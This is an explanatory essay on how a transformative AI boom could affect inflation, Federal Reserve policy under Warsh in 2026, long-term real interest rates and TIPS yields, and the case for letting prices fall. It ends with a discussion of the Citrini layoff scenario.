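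Furman's model leaves out any gain in productivity. It also assumes that people base their expectations on past data, not on what AI might do. The optimism in the St. Louis model therefore enters his calculation only through share prices, and if households are already spending in anticipation of higher wages, his estimate is too low. Still, a 0.6 percent increase in demand is far too small to force the Fed to raise rates sharply by itself. Under the Taylor rule, it would call for a rate increase of 0.3 percentage points if potential output stayed the same.

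Imports ease the pressure on prices in the United States but not worldwide, because the world has to make all its own chips. Aldasoro and colleagues report that prices of American exports with high AI content have risen markedly over two years, while other export prices have fallen or stayed about the same. One reason is that AI companies have increased their investment far more than chipmakers have. In *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that memory chip prices had roughly tripled and that data centres were driving up the price of electricity. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, saw the same pressure on software and water prices and on construction workers' pay, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*.

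Some of these costs reach consumers. The Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) reports that Apple raised its prices because of more expensive components, and that cars cost more because of the chips in them.

A rise in chip prices differs from general inflation, though. If total spending stays the same, people who pay more for laptops have less money for other things, which eases the pressure on other prices. American inflation in 2026 extends well beyond chips. In his August speech, Warsh put it at 3.7 percent over the past year and said that 54 percent of consumer goods and services had risen in price by more than 3 percent, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic. He also said that inflation had been too high for 65 months, which means it was above target for more than three years before the data-centre surge began. AI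 has since added to it, and so have a war in Iran and new tariffs in 2026.

The boom has also displaced other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that capital spending by the five largest investors in data centres may approach $1 trillion by 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024. Yet total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because people are building fewer homes. Furman finds that nonresidential construction spending excluding data centres and power, which includes factories, offices and warehouses, also fell 13 percent in a year after adjusting for construction costs. The Minneapolis Fed concludes that AI is heating the economy moderately, and warns that the pressure would increase if housing recovered while AI investment kept growing.

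There are some signs of higher supply too, but they are hard to interpret. American output per hour has grown by about 2.4 percent a year over the past three years, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s. The St. Louis Fed, however, puts growth in total factor productivity since late 2022 at 1.11 percent a year, slightly below its historical average. Both figures can be right, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment or firms make fuller use of existing capacity, and the St. Louis Fed's figure excludes both effects. The faster growth in output per hour also began before most companies had adopted AI. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, though he calls the signs debatable.

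### The dispute over interest rates in 2026

In late 2025, before he led the Fed, Warsh called AI a "significant disinflationary force" in the *Wall Street Journal*. He argued that if workers can produce more with the same resources, costs fall and the economy can grow faster without inflation, which gives the Fed room to lower rates. GlobeSt reported that President Trump, who nominated Warsh, wanted the policy rate cut to 1 percent. In February 2026, Trump spoke of 15 percent growth.

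Lower rates alone could not produce anything like that. About 4 percent of American workers were unemployed, so even if all of them found jobs and were as productive as everyone else, output would rise only once, by about 4 percent. The rest would have to come from higher potential output.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, warned the same month that demand from data centres "could raise inflation temporarily" unless the Fed acted to offset it. In a survey of 45 academic economists that GlobeSt describes, most expected only a small effect in either direction. Thirteen percent thought the AI boom would lower inflation by more than 0.2 percentage points, and 4 percent thought it would raise inflation by at least half a percentage point.

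Krugman accepted that AI could reduce production costs. But he objected that nobody yet knew how large the gains would be, while spending on chips and electricity was already happening. He also argued that faster productivity growth would probably require higher interest rates, because it would encourage companies to invest more.

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued that the right policy depends on whether people expect the productivity gain. A surprise gain allows lower rates, but if everyone expects the gain, companies and shareholders spend in advance and the Fed has to restrain them. Otherwise, he said, inflation would rebound and rates would later have to go even higher. The St. Louis simulations produced essentially the same result. Alberto Musalem, who heads the St. Louis Fed, called it "risky" to rely on future productivity to solve the present inflation problem,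 Axios reported.

After taking office, Warsh became more cautious about inflation but stayed optimistic about AI. At his first meeting as chairman, in June, the Fed dropped wording that had hinted at lower rates, according to Banking Dive. In July he called AI a "paradigm shift" still in its "first or second inning", according to The Pulse of NH's *‘Revolution’* (2026). The Fed also set up a task force on AI, productivity and jobs. Its leaders include Charles Jones, whose models of research and weak links underlie much of the theory of AI and growth, and the investor Marc Andreessen. The Fed left its rate unchanged in July, but the decision drew the most dissenting votes since 1970, according to Semafor's *Warsh’s hawkish turn meets its skeptics*.

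At Jackson Hole in August, Warsh said the potential for substantially higher growth was increasing. But he said the Fed's main concern at present should be prices, and that the task force's work would have no bearing on current decisions. On 16 September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. The vote was unanimous, and the increase was the first in three years, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*.

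In October, Warsh linked the surge in AI investment to inflation, according to *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026). On 28 October, the Fed voted ten to two to keep its rate unchanged. Warsh described productivity growth as strong, but said that inflation was too high and that energy prices had risen again (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

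On 16 November, at a Fed conference on AI and productivity, Fed Chairman Warsh said that AI might speed up the generation of ideas so much that growth could stay well above its long-run average. He didn't mention inflation, although it had accelerated the month before. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that many of his colleagues had signalled support for further interest rate increases, possibly as early as December.

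Over the year, the Fed has moved in the opposite direction from the one Warsh first proposed. That isn't evidence that he is wrong about AI's eventual effect on prices, because the September increase was a response to all the inflation in the economy, most of which has other causes. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls his argument a bet on the long run. It could be correct even though, as Levin notes, AI is clearly adding to inflation now.

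### The comparison with the 1990s

Warsh's case for lower rates draws on Alan Greenspan, who led the Fed during the internet boom. In the mid-1990s, before official statistics showed it, Greenspan noticed that companies were becoming more productive. He resisted calls to raise rates even though unemployment was low and growth was strong. American GDP grew by an average of more than 4 percent a year from 1997 to 2000, well above what most economists had thought possible without rising inflation, and inflation stayed low. A strong dollar and cheap oil helped keep it low, but the episode is still good evidence that fast growth doesn't cause inflation when capacity is growing too.

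The 1990s boom is weaker evidence for cutting rates. Krugman says that Greenspan made no cuts during the boom apart from an emergency reduction in 1998, when a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. That is almost right, but the Fed also lowered its rate by three quarters of a point between July 1995 and January 1996, after doubling it from 3 to 6 percent in the year before.

Rates were also much higher relative to inflation. In 1996 the policy rate was a little over 5 percent and inflation was about 2 percent, so the inflation-adjusted rate was more than 3 percent. In autumn 2026 the policy rate and inflation are both just under 4 percent, so the inflation-adjusted rate is about zero. If the Fed matched Greenspan's inflation-adjusted rate, it would raise rates by about three percentage points.

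Taylor's rule supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. With a natural rate of 1 percent, inflation of 3.7 percent and no output gap, it gives a policy rate of about 5.5 percent. If the Fed treated some of the inflation as a temporary effect of the oil price and used 3 percent instead, the rule would give 4.5 percent. The Kenan Institute compares three rules of this kind, and all imply tighter policy than the Fed had at midyear. The one that responds only to inflation implies the least tightening. It would also have allowed lower rates in the late 1990s, which gives some support to Warsh's reading of that period.

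Goolsbee asks whether 2026 is more like 1995, when few people had noticed the productivity surge, or 1999, when everyone was celebrating it and share prices already reflected it. The Fed raised rates in 1999. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* argues that business leaders now take an AI boom for granted even more than they did the internet boom. 1999 is the better comparison for investment and share prices. But many people in 1999 underestimated the internet's eventual effect, and AI's effect on output has barely begun. If that effect were several times larger than investors expect, much of the productivity gain would still come as a surprise.

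### What higher rates would do to a real boom

If the Fed overestimates how fast supply is growing, it will leave rates too low and let inflation rise. It may then have to raise rates so far that it causes a recession. An optimistic chairman makes this mistake more likely, though he has only one of the twelve votes.

The Fed could also keep rates too high. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026), an opinion piece by the economic strategist Dan Varroney, argues that if the Fed underestimates potential output, it could hold back the investment that would raise potential output. Suppose output and potential output both grow by 10 percent in a year, but the Fed still believes that potential output is growing by 2 percent. It would think output was almost 8 percent above potential, and if it followed Taylor's rule, it would raise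 the rate by almost four percentage points.

This mistake would be harmful, but the Fed would have good reason to correct it. Because there would be no actual output gap, inflation would fall below target instead of rising, and after a few quarters the Fed would have to revise its estimate of potential output. Greenspan's Fed drew much the same conclusion from the low inflation of the 1990s.

Higher interest rates can also help free resources for a boom. In the fully automated economy described earlier, growth of 10 percent a year required people to save 45 percent of their income instead of 25 percent. If firms in such an economy try to invest 45 percent of output while households still try to consume 75 percent, their combined demand is 120 percent of what the economy can produce. Spending has to fall, and higher rates encourage people to save more and postpone projects with low returns.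 The shift from housing to data centres is a small example.

Spending on the machines themselves might be among the last to fall when interest rates rise. In that illustrative economy, a machine produces a third of its value every year and loses 5 percent to wear, so it earns its owner about 28 percent a year. A rise of several points in interest rates would stop many people from building a house long before it stopped a firm from buying such a machine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, describes the current boom as one that the Fed can't cool, and says the attempt hurts ordinary businesses and households.

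Today's AI investments are riskier than those imaginary machines. AI companies raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2023, so they now depend more on the cost of borrowing. They might also cut back suddenly if profits disappointed. Furman estimates that the end of the data-centre boom and the loss of the related stock market gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That would be much milder than the slump in the St. Louis simulation of false news. But he doesn't treat the estimate as definitive, and a financial panic could make the damage much worse.

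None of this limits growth that comes from higher capacity. If machines let the economy produce 10 percent more every year, spending can also grow by 10 percent a year without causing inflation. But before the machines are ready, a mistake by the Fed or by investors could delay the boom. If high interest rates held growth to 2 percent for the first two years of what would otherwise be a 15-year boom, average growth would fall from 10 to 8.9 percent. A two-year delay would matter much more for short-term predictions such as Musk's, that double-digit growth would arrive within 12 to 18 months.

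## What interest rates say about expected growth

The Fed controls the rate on very short loans, but investors set the rate on 30-year loans to the American government. If many of them expected growth of ten percent a year, that rate should already be much higher. Some economists therefore treat today's long-term rates as evidence that such fast growth is not coming soon.

The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn on top of inflation. The US Treasury sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the yearly return to someone who buys one today and holds it until it matures, is therefore a real rate.

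### Why fast growth should raise real rates

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. People are impatient, so they value next year's dollar a little less than today's. They also value it less if they expect to be richer by then. If every 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by *θ* (theta) percent, the dollar loses *θ* times the growth of consumption each year. Lending is worthwhile only if the interest makes up for both losses:

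real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × growth of consumption per person

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. If impatience is 1 percent and *θ* is one, consumption growth of 2 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent implies a rate of 11 percent. At a lower rate, people would borrow against their future wealth or stop saving, and the shortage of savings would push the rate up.

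Korinek and Suh's formula for growth under full automation is the same rule solved for growth, with *θ* set to 2. Their growth rate of 18 percent corresponds to a real interest rate of 40 percent.

The rule is about consumption, so a boom that consists mostly of building data centres has less effect on interest rates. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, points out that technology makes up about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption.

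Demand for capital also raises rates. In the automated economy, machines earn 28 percent a year, so a firm gains by borrowing at any real rate below that, and firms would bid against each other for savings. This has probably begun on a small scale. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real yields in the major economies were at their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds.

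In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) add that fear of extinction from AI would also raise real interest rates. People who think humanity may soon die out have less reason to save, so each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about a point to the rate. Share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today, and extinction would eliminate them.

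### How well past rates have predicted growth

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But the periods overlap and growth in the four countries moves together, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than the charts suggest.

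They also used forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years, from a survey covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in real rates.

If that half point is the right value of *θ*, growth of 10 percent implies a real rate of 6 percent instead of 11. Even the 6 percent figure extrapolates far beyond the data, because forecasters normally revise their growth expectations by a fraction of a point, and an AI boom would mean a revision of eight points.

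Earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that those studies used shorter-term rates, rougher measures of expected inflation, or both. Growth drives rates over decades, but short-term rates can mislead because a central bank that raises them slows the economy for a year or two.

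Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post. They concluded that either AI is unlikely to transform the economy in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will.

### What chance of a boom fits today's yield

The 30-year real yield has risen considerably since May 2023, when it was 1.6 percent and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited it as evidence against the early arrival of AGI (AI that can do everything people can). Basil Halperin put it at 2.75 percent in a podcast recorded on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called that the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. An auction on 20 August 2026 produced a real yield of 2.973 percent, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*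 (2026).

The yield on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds, which includes compensation for inflation, was 5.295 percent on 23 November (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). In August, bond prices implied inflation of 2.24 percent a year over the next 30 years, by Kotok's calculation in *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). If that has not changed much, the 30-year real yield is now about 3 percent. The ten-year real yield was 2.95 percent in early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

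The Ramsey rule shows roughly how likely investors could think a boom is and still accept an interest rate of 3 percent. One example is a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent for the last 20 of those years, people end up 4.5 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. With *θ* at one, the payment is worth 4.5 times less to them. If they expect this, they will pay less for the bond today, which raises its yield.

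| Chance of a boom that lasts to the end of the 30 years | Starts in 5 years | Starts in 10 years | Starts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.3 points | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |
| 25% | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 50% | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| 100% | +6.7 | +5.3 | +2.6 |

If a boom has a 50% chance of happening, bond yields rise by much less than half the amount they would if it were certain. Bonds are most useful to their owners if the boom doesn't happen, so people who are unsure about it still want to hold them.

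How much an expected boom could be adding to today's 3 percent yield depends on what the yield would be if investors expected no boom. The Ramsey rule, with *θ* at one and ordinary growth of 2 percent, puts that baseline at 3 percent, which would mean an expected boom adds nothing. If the baseline is 2.5 percent, today's yield is consistent with a 17 percent chance of ten percent growth from about 2036. If it is 2 percent, the chance is about a third.

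The value of *θ* matters even more. Chow and colleagues note that economists usually set it between 0.5 and 5. At 0.5, the rule gives a yield of 2 percent under ordinary growth, and today's 3 percent would fit a 48 percent chance of a boom from 2036. That figure overstates what investors believe, because it attributes the whole extra percentage point to AI and none to government deficits. But its sensitivity to *θ* shows that nobody can infer a precise probability from the bond market.

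The yield is much better evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom. If they saw a 90 percent chance of a boom starting in 2031, the yield would be about 7.5 percent with *θ* at 1 and a starting point of 2.5 percent. With *θ* at 0.5 and a starting point of 2 percent, it would still be about 4.7 percent. Halperin similarly thinks growth above 10 percent would certainly push rates up a lot, but that an expected rise to 5 percent would be hard to detect, even though growth that fast would be astounding.

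In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) calculates the effect in more detail. Maresca assumes that productivity growth jumps to 30 percent a year once transformative AI arrives, and takes the likely arrival dates from two sets of published forecasts. In the version closest to Chow and colleagues' model, the 30-year real rate is 5.7 or 7.2 percent, depending on the forecasts, compared with 2.8 percent if nobody expects such AI. Today's yield is far closer to 2.8 percent.

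The one-year rate hardly changes in that calculation. It is about 3.1 percent because few people expect the enormous growth to come within the year, even though they expect it later. A one-year rate is therefore very weak evidence about growth in 2040, though *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* called a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years.

### Why yields rose in 2026

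The ordinary 30-year yield rose by about a percentage point from its low in February to its high in October. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) showed that the rise in ten-year yields was mostly in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't explain most of it. Growth expectations and government borrowing are both possible explanations.

A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks bond yields may be rising because investors anticipate an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). By one measure, expectations of stronger growth were the main cause of the rise (Phillips, 2026, *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*). The Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through its effect on growth expectations, but considered inflation and deficits more important (The News International,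 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*).

By the same method as the table, 0.2 percentage points is consistent with a 7 percent chance of ten percent growth from 2036. It is equally consistent with investors being certain that growth will be 0.2 points faster and giving no thought to a boom.

In Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026), about 80 percent of a panel of finance experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening government finances had contributed substantially to the rise in yields, though many added that other causes mattered too.

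If hopes for AI had raised yields, bad news about AI should lower them, and two sell-offs in AI shares offered a rough test of this. In mid-October, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points in a day during an AI scare, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). But in early November, yields barely moved when AI shares fell over worries about data-centre permits and regulation. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as support for the view that deficits explain the rise in yields. Two episodes with different results can't settle whether AI raised yields, particularly since frightened shareholders often buy government bonds whatever they think about long-run growth.

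### Why investors could be wrong or hard to read

Bond prices combine the opinions of many well-informed people with money at stake, but investors have little practice at judging unprecedented events. For example, American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China closed off Wuhan because of the coronavirus.

Anyone who is sure that investors underestimate AI's effect on growth could profit by betting against long-term bonds. If the real yield rose from 3 to 5 percent, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose 44 percent of its value. But the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, which could take years, and someone who expects explosive growth may expect to earn more from shares in chipmakers. The people in San Francisco who expect such growth are also few compared with the buyers of American government debt, who include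 pension funds and foreign central banks. They can therefore invest tens of billions of dollars in AI without having much effect on bond yields.

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone shares equally in growth. If most gains went to a minority, many people outside it would have no reason to save less. Someone whose consumption will not grow is willing to lend at 1 percent, and someone who fears losing a job to AI might accept an even lower rate.

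Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model by Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, workers who can't invest in risky assets save desperately because they expect to lose their wages. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points a year. The model seems to exaggerate the effect on bonds, since the poorer half of American households own only a few percent of the country's wealth and many better-off workers already hold shares through their pensions.

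Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI.

Taken at face value, this means that good news about AI made investors expect slower consumption growth or a lower risk of catastrophe. Neither seems a natural reaction. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. The gains may go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds, wealthy owners of AI may save much of what they gain, and faster growth could make government debt safer. PIMCO, a large bond investor, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that workers save more because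 they fear for their jobs. Another study that Andrews and Farboodi cite found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download. That would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely. But 30 releases is a small sample, and yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 days before the release.

Maresca's 2025 model shows how interest rates could be high for a reason other than growth. In the main version, AI takes over all work on arrival, and the income from that work goes to households in proportion to the wealth they own at that moment. Before then, each household tries to build up more wealth than the others, so it will lend only if the interest makes up for falling behind. All households save more, so none ends up with a larger share, but one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent while productivity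 is still growing at its ordinary pace.

Maresca admits that the model's saving rate of about 80 percent is extreme, but even with a much weaker race for wealth, high interest rates would no longer imply fast growth. Today's low interest rates would be stronger evidence against AI arriving soon if investors expected such a race, but very little evidence against it if they expected frightened workers to save more.

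New goods also complicate the rule. Suppose consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but statisticians record only 4 percent because they miss the value of new goods. They then overstate inflation by 6 points. TIPS compensate investors for official inflation, so with *θ* at one, investors would accept a yield of 5 percent instead of 11. The rule would still fit the official figures. TIPS yields are therefore a guide to measured growth, which can understate how much people's lives will change.

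New goods could also keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. Chow and colleagues accept that in this case even fast measured growth would not raise real rates. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that different kinds of growth can affect saving differently. But past growth also brought new goods, and real rates still rose somewhat with expected growth. For that relationship to disappear, AI would have to create new wants considerably faster than earlier technology did.

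### Would high rates choke off the boom?

A central bank slows the economy when it holds the real interest rate above the natural rate. If growth of ten percent raised the natural rate to 11 percent, a real rate of 11 percent would therefore not stop the boom. With inflation at its target of 2 percent, Taylor's rule would give a policy rate of 13 percent. Rates that high helped cause a deep recession in the early 1980s, but the natural rate at the time was only a few percent. With a natural rate of 11 percent, a policy rate of 5 percent would be extremely loose and would soon cause high inflation.

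Machines that earn 28 percent would still be worth building at a real interest rate of 11 percent. Firms would cancel less profitable projects, which would free resources for building the machines.

Governments could afford such rates once the boom was under way. At an interest rate of 11 percent and growth of 10 percent, existing debt grows about 1 percent a year faster than the economy, just as it does at an interest rate of 3 percent and growth of 2 percent.

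The years before the boom would be more dangerous, because long-term rates would rise before incomes did. If a government with debts equal to a year's GDP had to pay a real rate of 6 percent while the economy grew by 2 percent, its debt would grow from 100 to about 104 percent of GDP in a year, even if taxes covered all its other spending. Home buyers would face higher mortgage rates before their wages rose. Owners of old bonds would also lose money. A rise in the real yield from 3 to 6 percent would cut the value of a single payment due in 30 years by 58 percent. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after much smaller percentage losses on its bonds. Many such failures could cut off credit to the firms building the machines, even if those machines would have earned far more than the interest.

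## Whether spending and money could keep pace with output

An economy that produces 10 percent more every year needs buyers for the extra output. Some people worry that this would require a lot of new money. Others worry that workers who lose their jobs to AI couldn't afford the extra output, leaving much of it unsold.

Total spending on final output is nominal GDP, which grows with both prices and output:

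1 + growth of spending = (1 + inflation) × (1 + real growth)

Spending growth is roughly inflation plus real growth when both rates are small. If output grows by 10 percent a year and the central bank wants 2 percent inflation, spending has to grow by 12.2 percent a year (1.10 × 1.02). If spending grows by only 5 percent, close to the American average of recent decades, prices fall by 4.5 percent a year (1.05 / 1.10). After 15 years, output is 4.2 times as large in both cases, but prices have risen by about a third with the faster spending growth and halved with the slower.

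Money is unlikely to run short. Commercial banks create most of it by crediting borrowers' accounts with new loans. Central banks can encourage lending by lowering interest rates, or create more money themselves. In China, total spending grew by about 16 percent a year between 1978 and 2008, while real output grew by close to 10 percent.

A central bank could therefore aim for either path, but it has to decide how much spending to encourage before it knows how fast output will grow.

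| Real growth | Inflation if spending grows 5% | Inflation if spending grows 12.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 10% |
| 5% | 0% | 6.9% |
| 10% | −4.5% | 2% |

If the central bank prepares for a boom that doesn't come, inflation runs at 10 percent until the bank corrects its mistake. It could instead keep spending growth at 5 percent whether or not the boom comes, a policy called nominal income targeting. Inflation then stays near 3 percent without a boom, and prices fall with one. Under this policy, the bank doesn't have to estimate potential output, which the Fed finds hard to do.

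### The case for letting prices fall

In *Less Than Zero* (1997), the American economist George Selgin argues that prices should fall when goods become cheaper to produce and rise when a war or a bad harvest makes them scarcer. He calls this the productivity norm. Total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year from 1948 to 1976. Under the norm, consumer prices would have roughly halved over that period, but they nearly tripled.

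Falling prices have a bad reputation largely because of the Depression. Between 1929 and 1933, American prices and output both fell by about a quarter because people were spending far less. Selgin's main counterexample is Britain from 1873 to 1896, when wholesale prices fell by about a third while real incomes rose. This is good evidence that an economy can grow while prices fall, but British prices fell by less than 2 percent a year, so it is weaker evidence about a fall of 4.5 percent a year.

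The norm has two versions, which would give very different results under full automation. In one, prices fall as total factor productivity rises, and in the other, they fall as output per worker rises. Suppose the economy grows by 10 percent a year only because machines build more machines, while technology stays fixed and the workforce grows by 0.5 percent a year. Under the first version, prices don't fall at all, because output per unit of input hasn't changed. Under the second, they fall by almost 9 percent a year. The choice mattered much less in the economy Selgin was writing about.

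*Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs* (Caratelli and Halperin, 2025) gives a more precise argument for letting prices fall. Menu costs are the fixed costs of changing a price, such as printing new menus, relabelling shelves or working out what to charge. Studies have directly measured them at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of a firm's annual revenue.

On a Mercatus Center podcast, Basil Halperin explained the result with a town of 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive. Suppose its productivity doubles, so its price should halve relative to the others. If the central bank keeps the average price constant, the other 99 firms have to raise their prices by about 0.7 percent, and all 100 pay the menu cost. If it lets the average fall by 0.7 percent, only the more productive firm has to change its price. Total spending then stays the same, because output rises by 0.7 percent.

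The textbook model supports a steady price level instead. In that model, firms can change their prices only at random times, so some are stuck with the wrong price. The damage grows faster than the error, so many small errors do less harm than a few large ones. Halperin thinks menu costs fit the data better, because online sellers rarely make tiny price changes and firms changed prices more often during the pandemic. He acknowledges that economists still disagree about this.

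In a model that Caratelli and Halperin fit to American data from 1984 to 2019, replacing an inflation target with a policy of keeping money wages steady is worth as much as a 0.32 percent rise in consumption. An economy growing by 10 percent a year grows by that percentage in about 12 days. AI could reduce menu costs, which are the costs of changing prices. Halperin mentions electronic shelf labels and AI agents that shop for people, though he knows of no thorough study of their effects.

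The argument depends on progress being uneven. If every firm becomes equally productive at once, no relative price has to change, and zero inflation is best in their model too. By the same reasoning, if 99 of the 100 firms doubled their productivity, it would be cheaper to let wages rise and have the remaining firm raise its price. The overall price level should therefore fall if AI makes a few things much cheaper to produce, but stay roughly steady if it lowers the cost of producing almost everything at the same pace.

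Halperin said in March 2026 that he hoped to release a paper called *Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity* that summer. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

### Debts, wages and the zero bound

Falling prices make existing debts harder to repay. Someone who borrows at 6 percent and expects 2 percent inflation expects a real interest rate of about 4 percent. If prices fall by 4.5 percent a year instead, the real rate is 11 percent, which could ruin a borrower whose income doesn't grow.

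But if the borrower's money income rises by 5 percent a year, along with total spending, the loan is about as easy to repay as it would have been without the boom. Under a 2 percent inflation target, that income would rise by about 12 percent a year, and the lender would get no share of the boom. Caratelli and Halperin cite two earlier studies in which keeping nominal income steady is the best policy when debts are fixed in money. Lenders then share the gains when prices fall in good times and the losses when prices rise in bad ones.

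Wages are a more serious problem, because AI may reduce workers' share of income. Suppose output grows by 10 percent a year but real wages rise by only 1 percent. With 2 percent inflation, average money wages grow by about 3 percent a year. If prices instead fall by 4.5 percent a year, money wages have to fall by about 3.6 percent a year, even though they buy slightly more each year. Workers strongly resist cuts in money wages, so firms would probably lay people off instead.

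*Less Than Zero* and the menu-cost model don't resolve this conflict. In Caratelli and Halperin's simplest model, a central bank can hold both money wages and total spending steady, but it can't do both when workers' share of income falls. In the example with 1 percent real wage growth, steady money wages would require prices to fall by 1 percent a year and spending to grow by almost 9 percent, far more than 5 percent.

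Resistance to wage cuts can justify more inflation than central banks aim for today. *Downward nominal wage rigidity and the optimal inflation target* estimates that the best inflation rate is above 3 percent under a broad range of assumptions and could be as high as 8.8 percent.

Falling prices are also dangerous because central banks can't cut interest rates far below zero without savers switching to cash. Suppose the natural rate of interest is 1 percent and prices fall by 4.5 percent a year. The central bank would then need a policy rate of about −3.6 percent. But if growth of 10 percent raised the natural rate to 11 percent, as the Ramsey rule implies, the policy rate would be 6 percent. With prices falling that fast, the bank could keep its rate above zero as long as the natural rate exceeded about 5 percent.

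This protection would fail if frightened workers saved so much that the natural rate stayed low, as in one of Maresca's models. Scott Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, finds the assumptions about income distribution in such models implausible. He has long advocated nominal income targeting and shares Halperin's view that it works fairly well whether the main problem is sticky prices, sticky wages or fixed debts.

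Other economists see no need for a new target. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, argues that AI makes it harder to estimate potential output and the natural rate but doesn't change what central banks should try to achieve. Another reason to keep the current target is that people have already written loans and wage agreements with it in mind.

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, find that controlling inflation hardly slows the adoption of AI. If it did, that would be a strong reason to change the target. In their model, firms first have to train workers and reorganise, which adds to demand before it raises output. A central bank that fights the resulting inflation aggressively reduces output and working hours for a while, with little effect on how fast firms adopt the technology.

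In the paper's data on loans by large American banks since early 2023, credit for investment grew about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This fits the model, but the suppliers had unusually full order books, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary company adopting AI would react to higher rates.

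If workers shared fully in the boom, a central bank could let prices fall without much harm. If they didn't, and prices fell 4.5 percent a year, the damage from unemployment would far exceed any savings in menu costs, so an inflation rate near today's target would be safer.

### Layoffs and "ghost GDP"

In February 2026, investment analysts at Citrini Research published a widely read essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. They call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface, which OODA Loop reprinted in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, and the laid-off workers spend less. Other companies then lose sales, cut costs by buying more AI, and lay off more people.

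Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* summarizes Citrini's scenario, in which unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, share prices fall 38 percent from their peak, and the economy is in a recession and a deflationary spiral. Yet output per hour is growing faster than at any time since the 1950s, and nominal GDP is growing at a mid-to-high single-digit rate. Citrini uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

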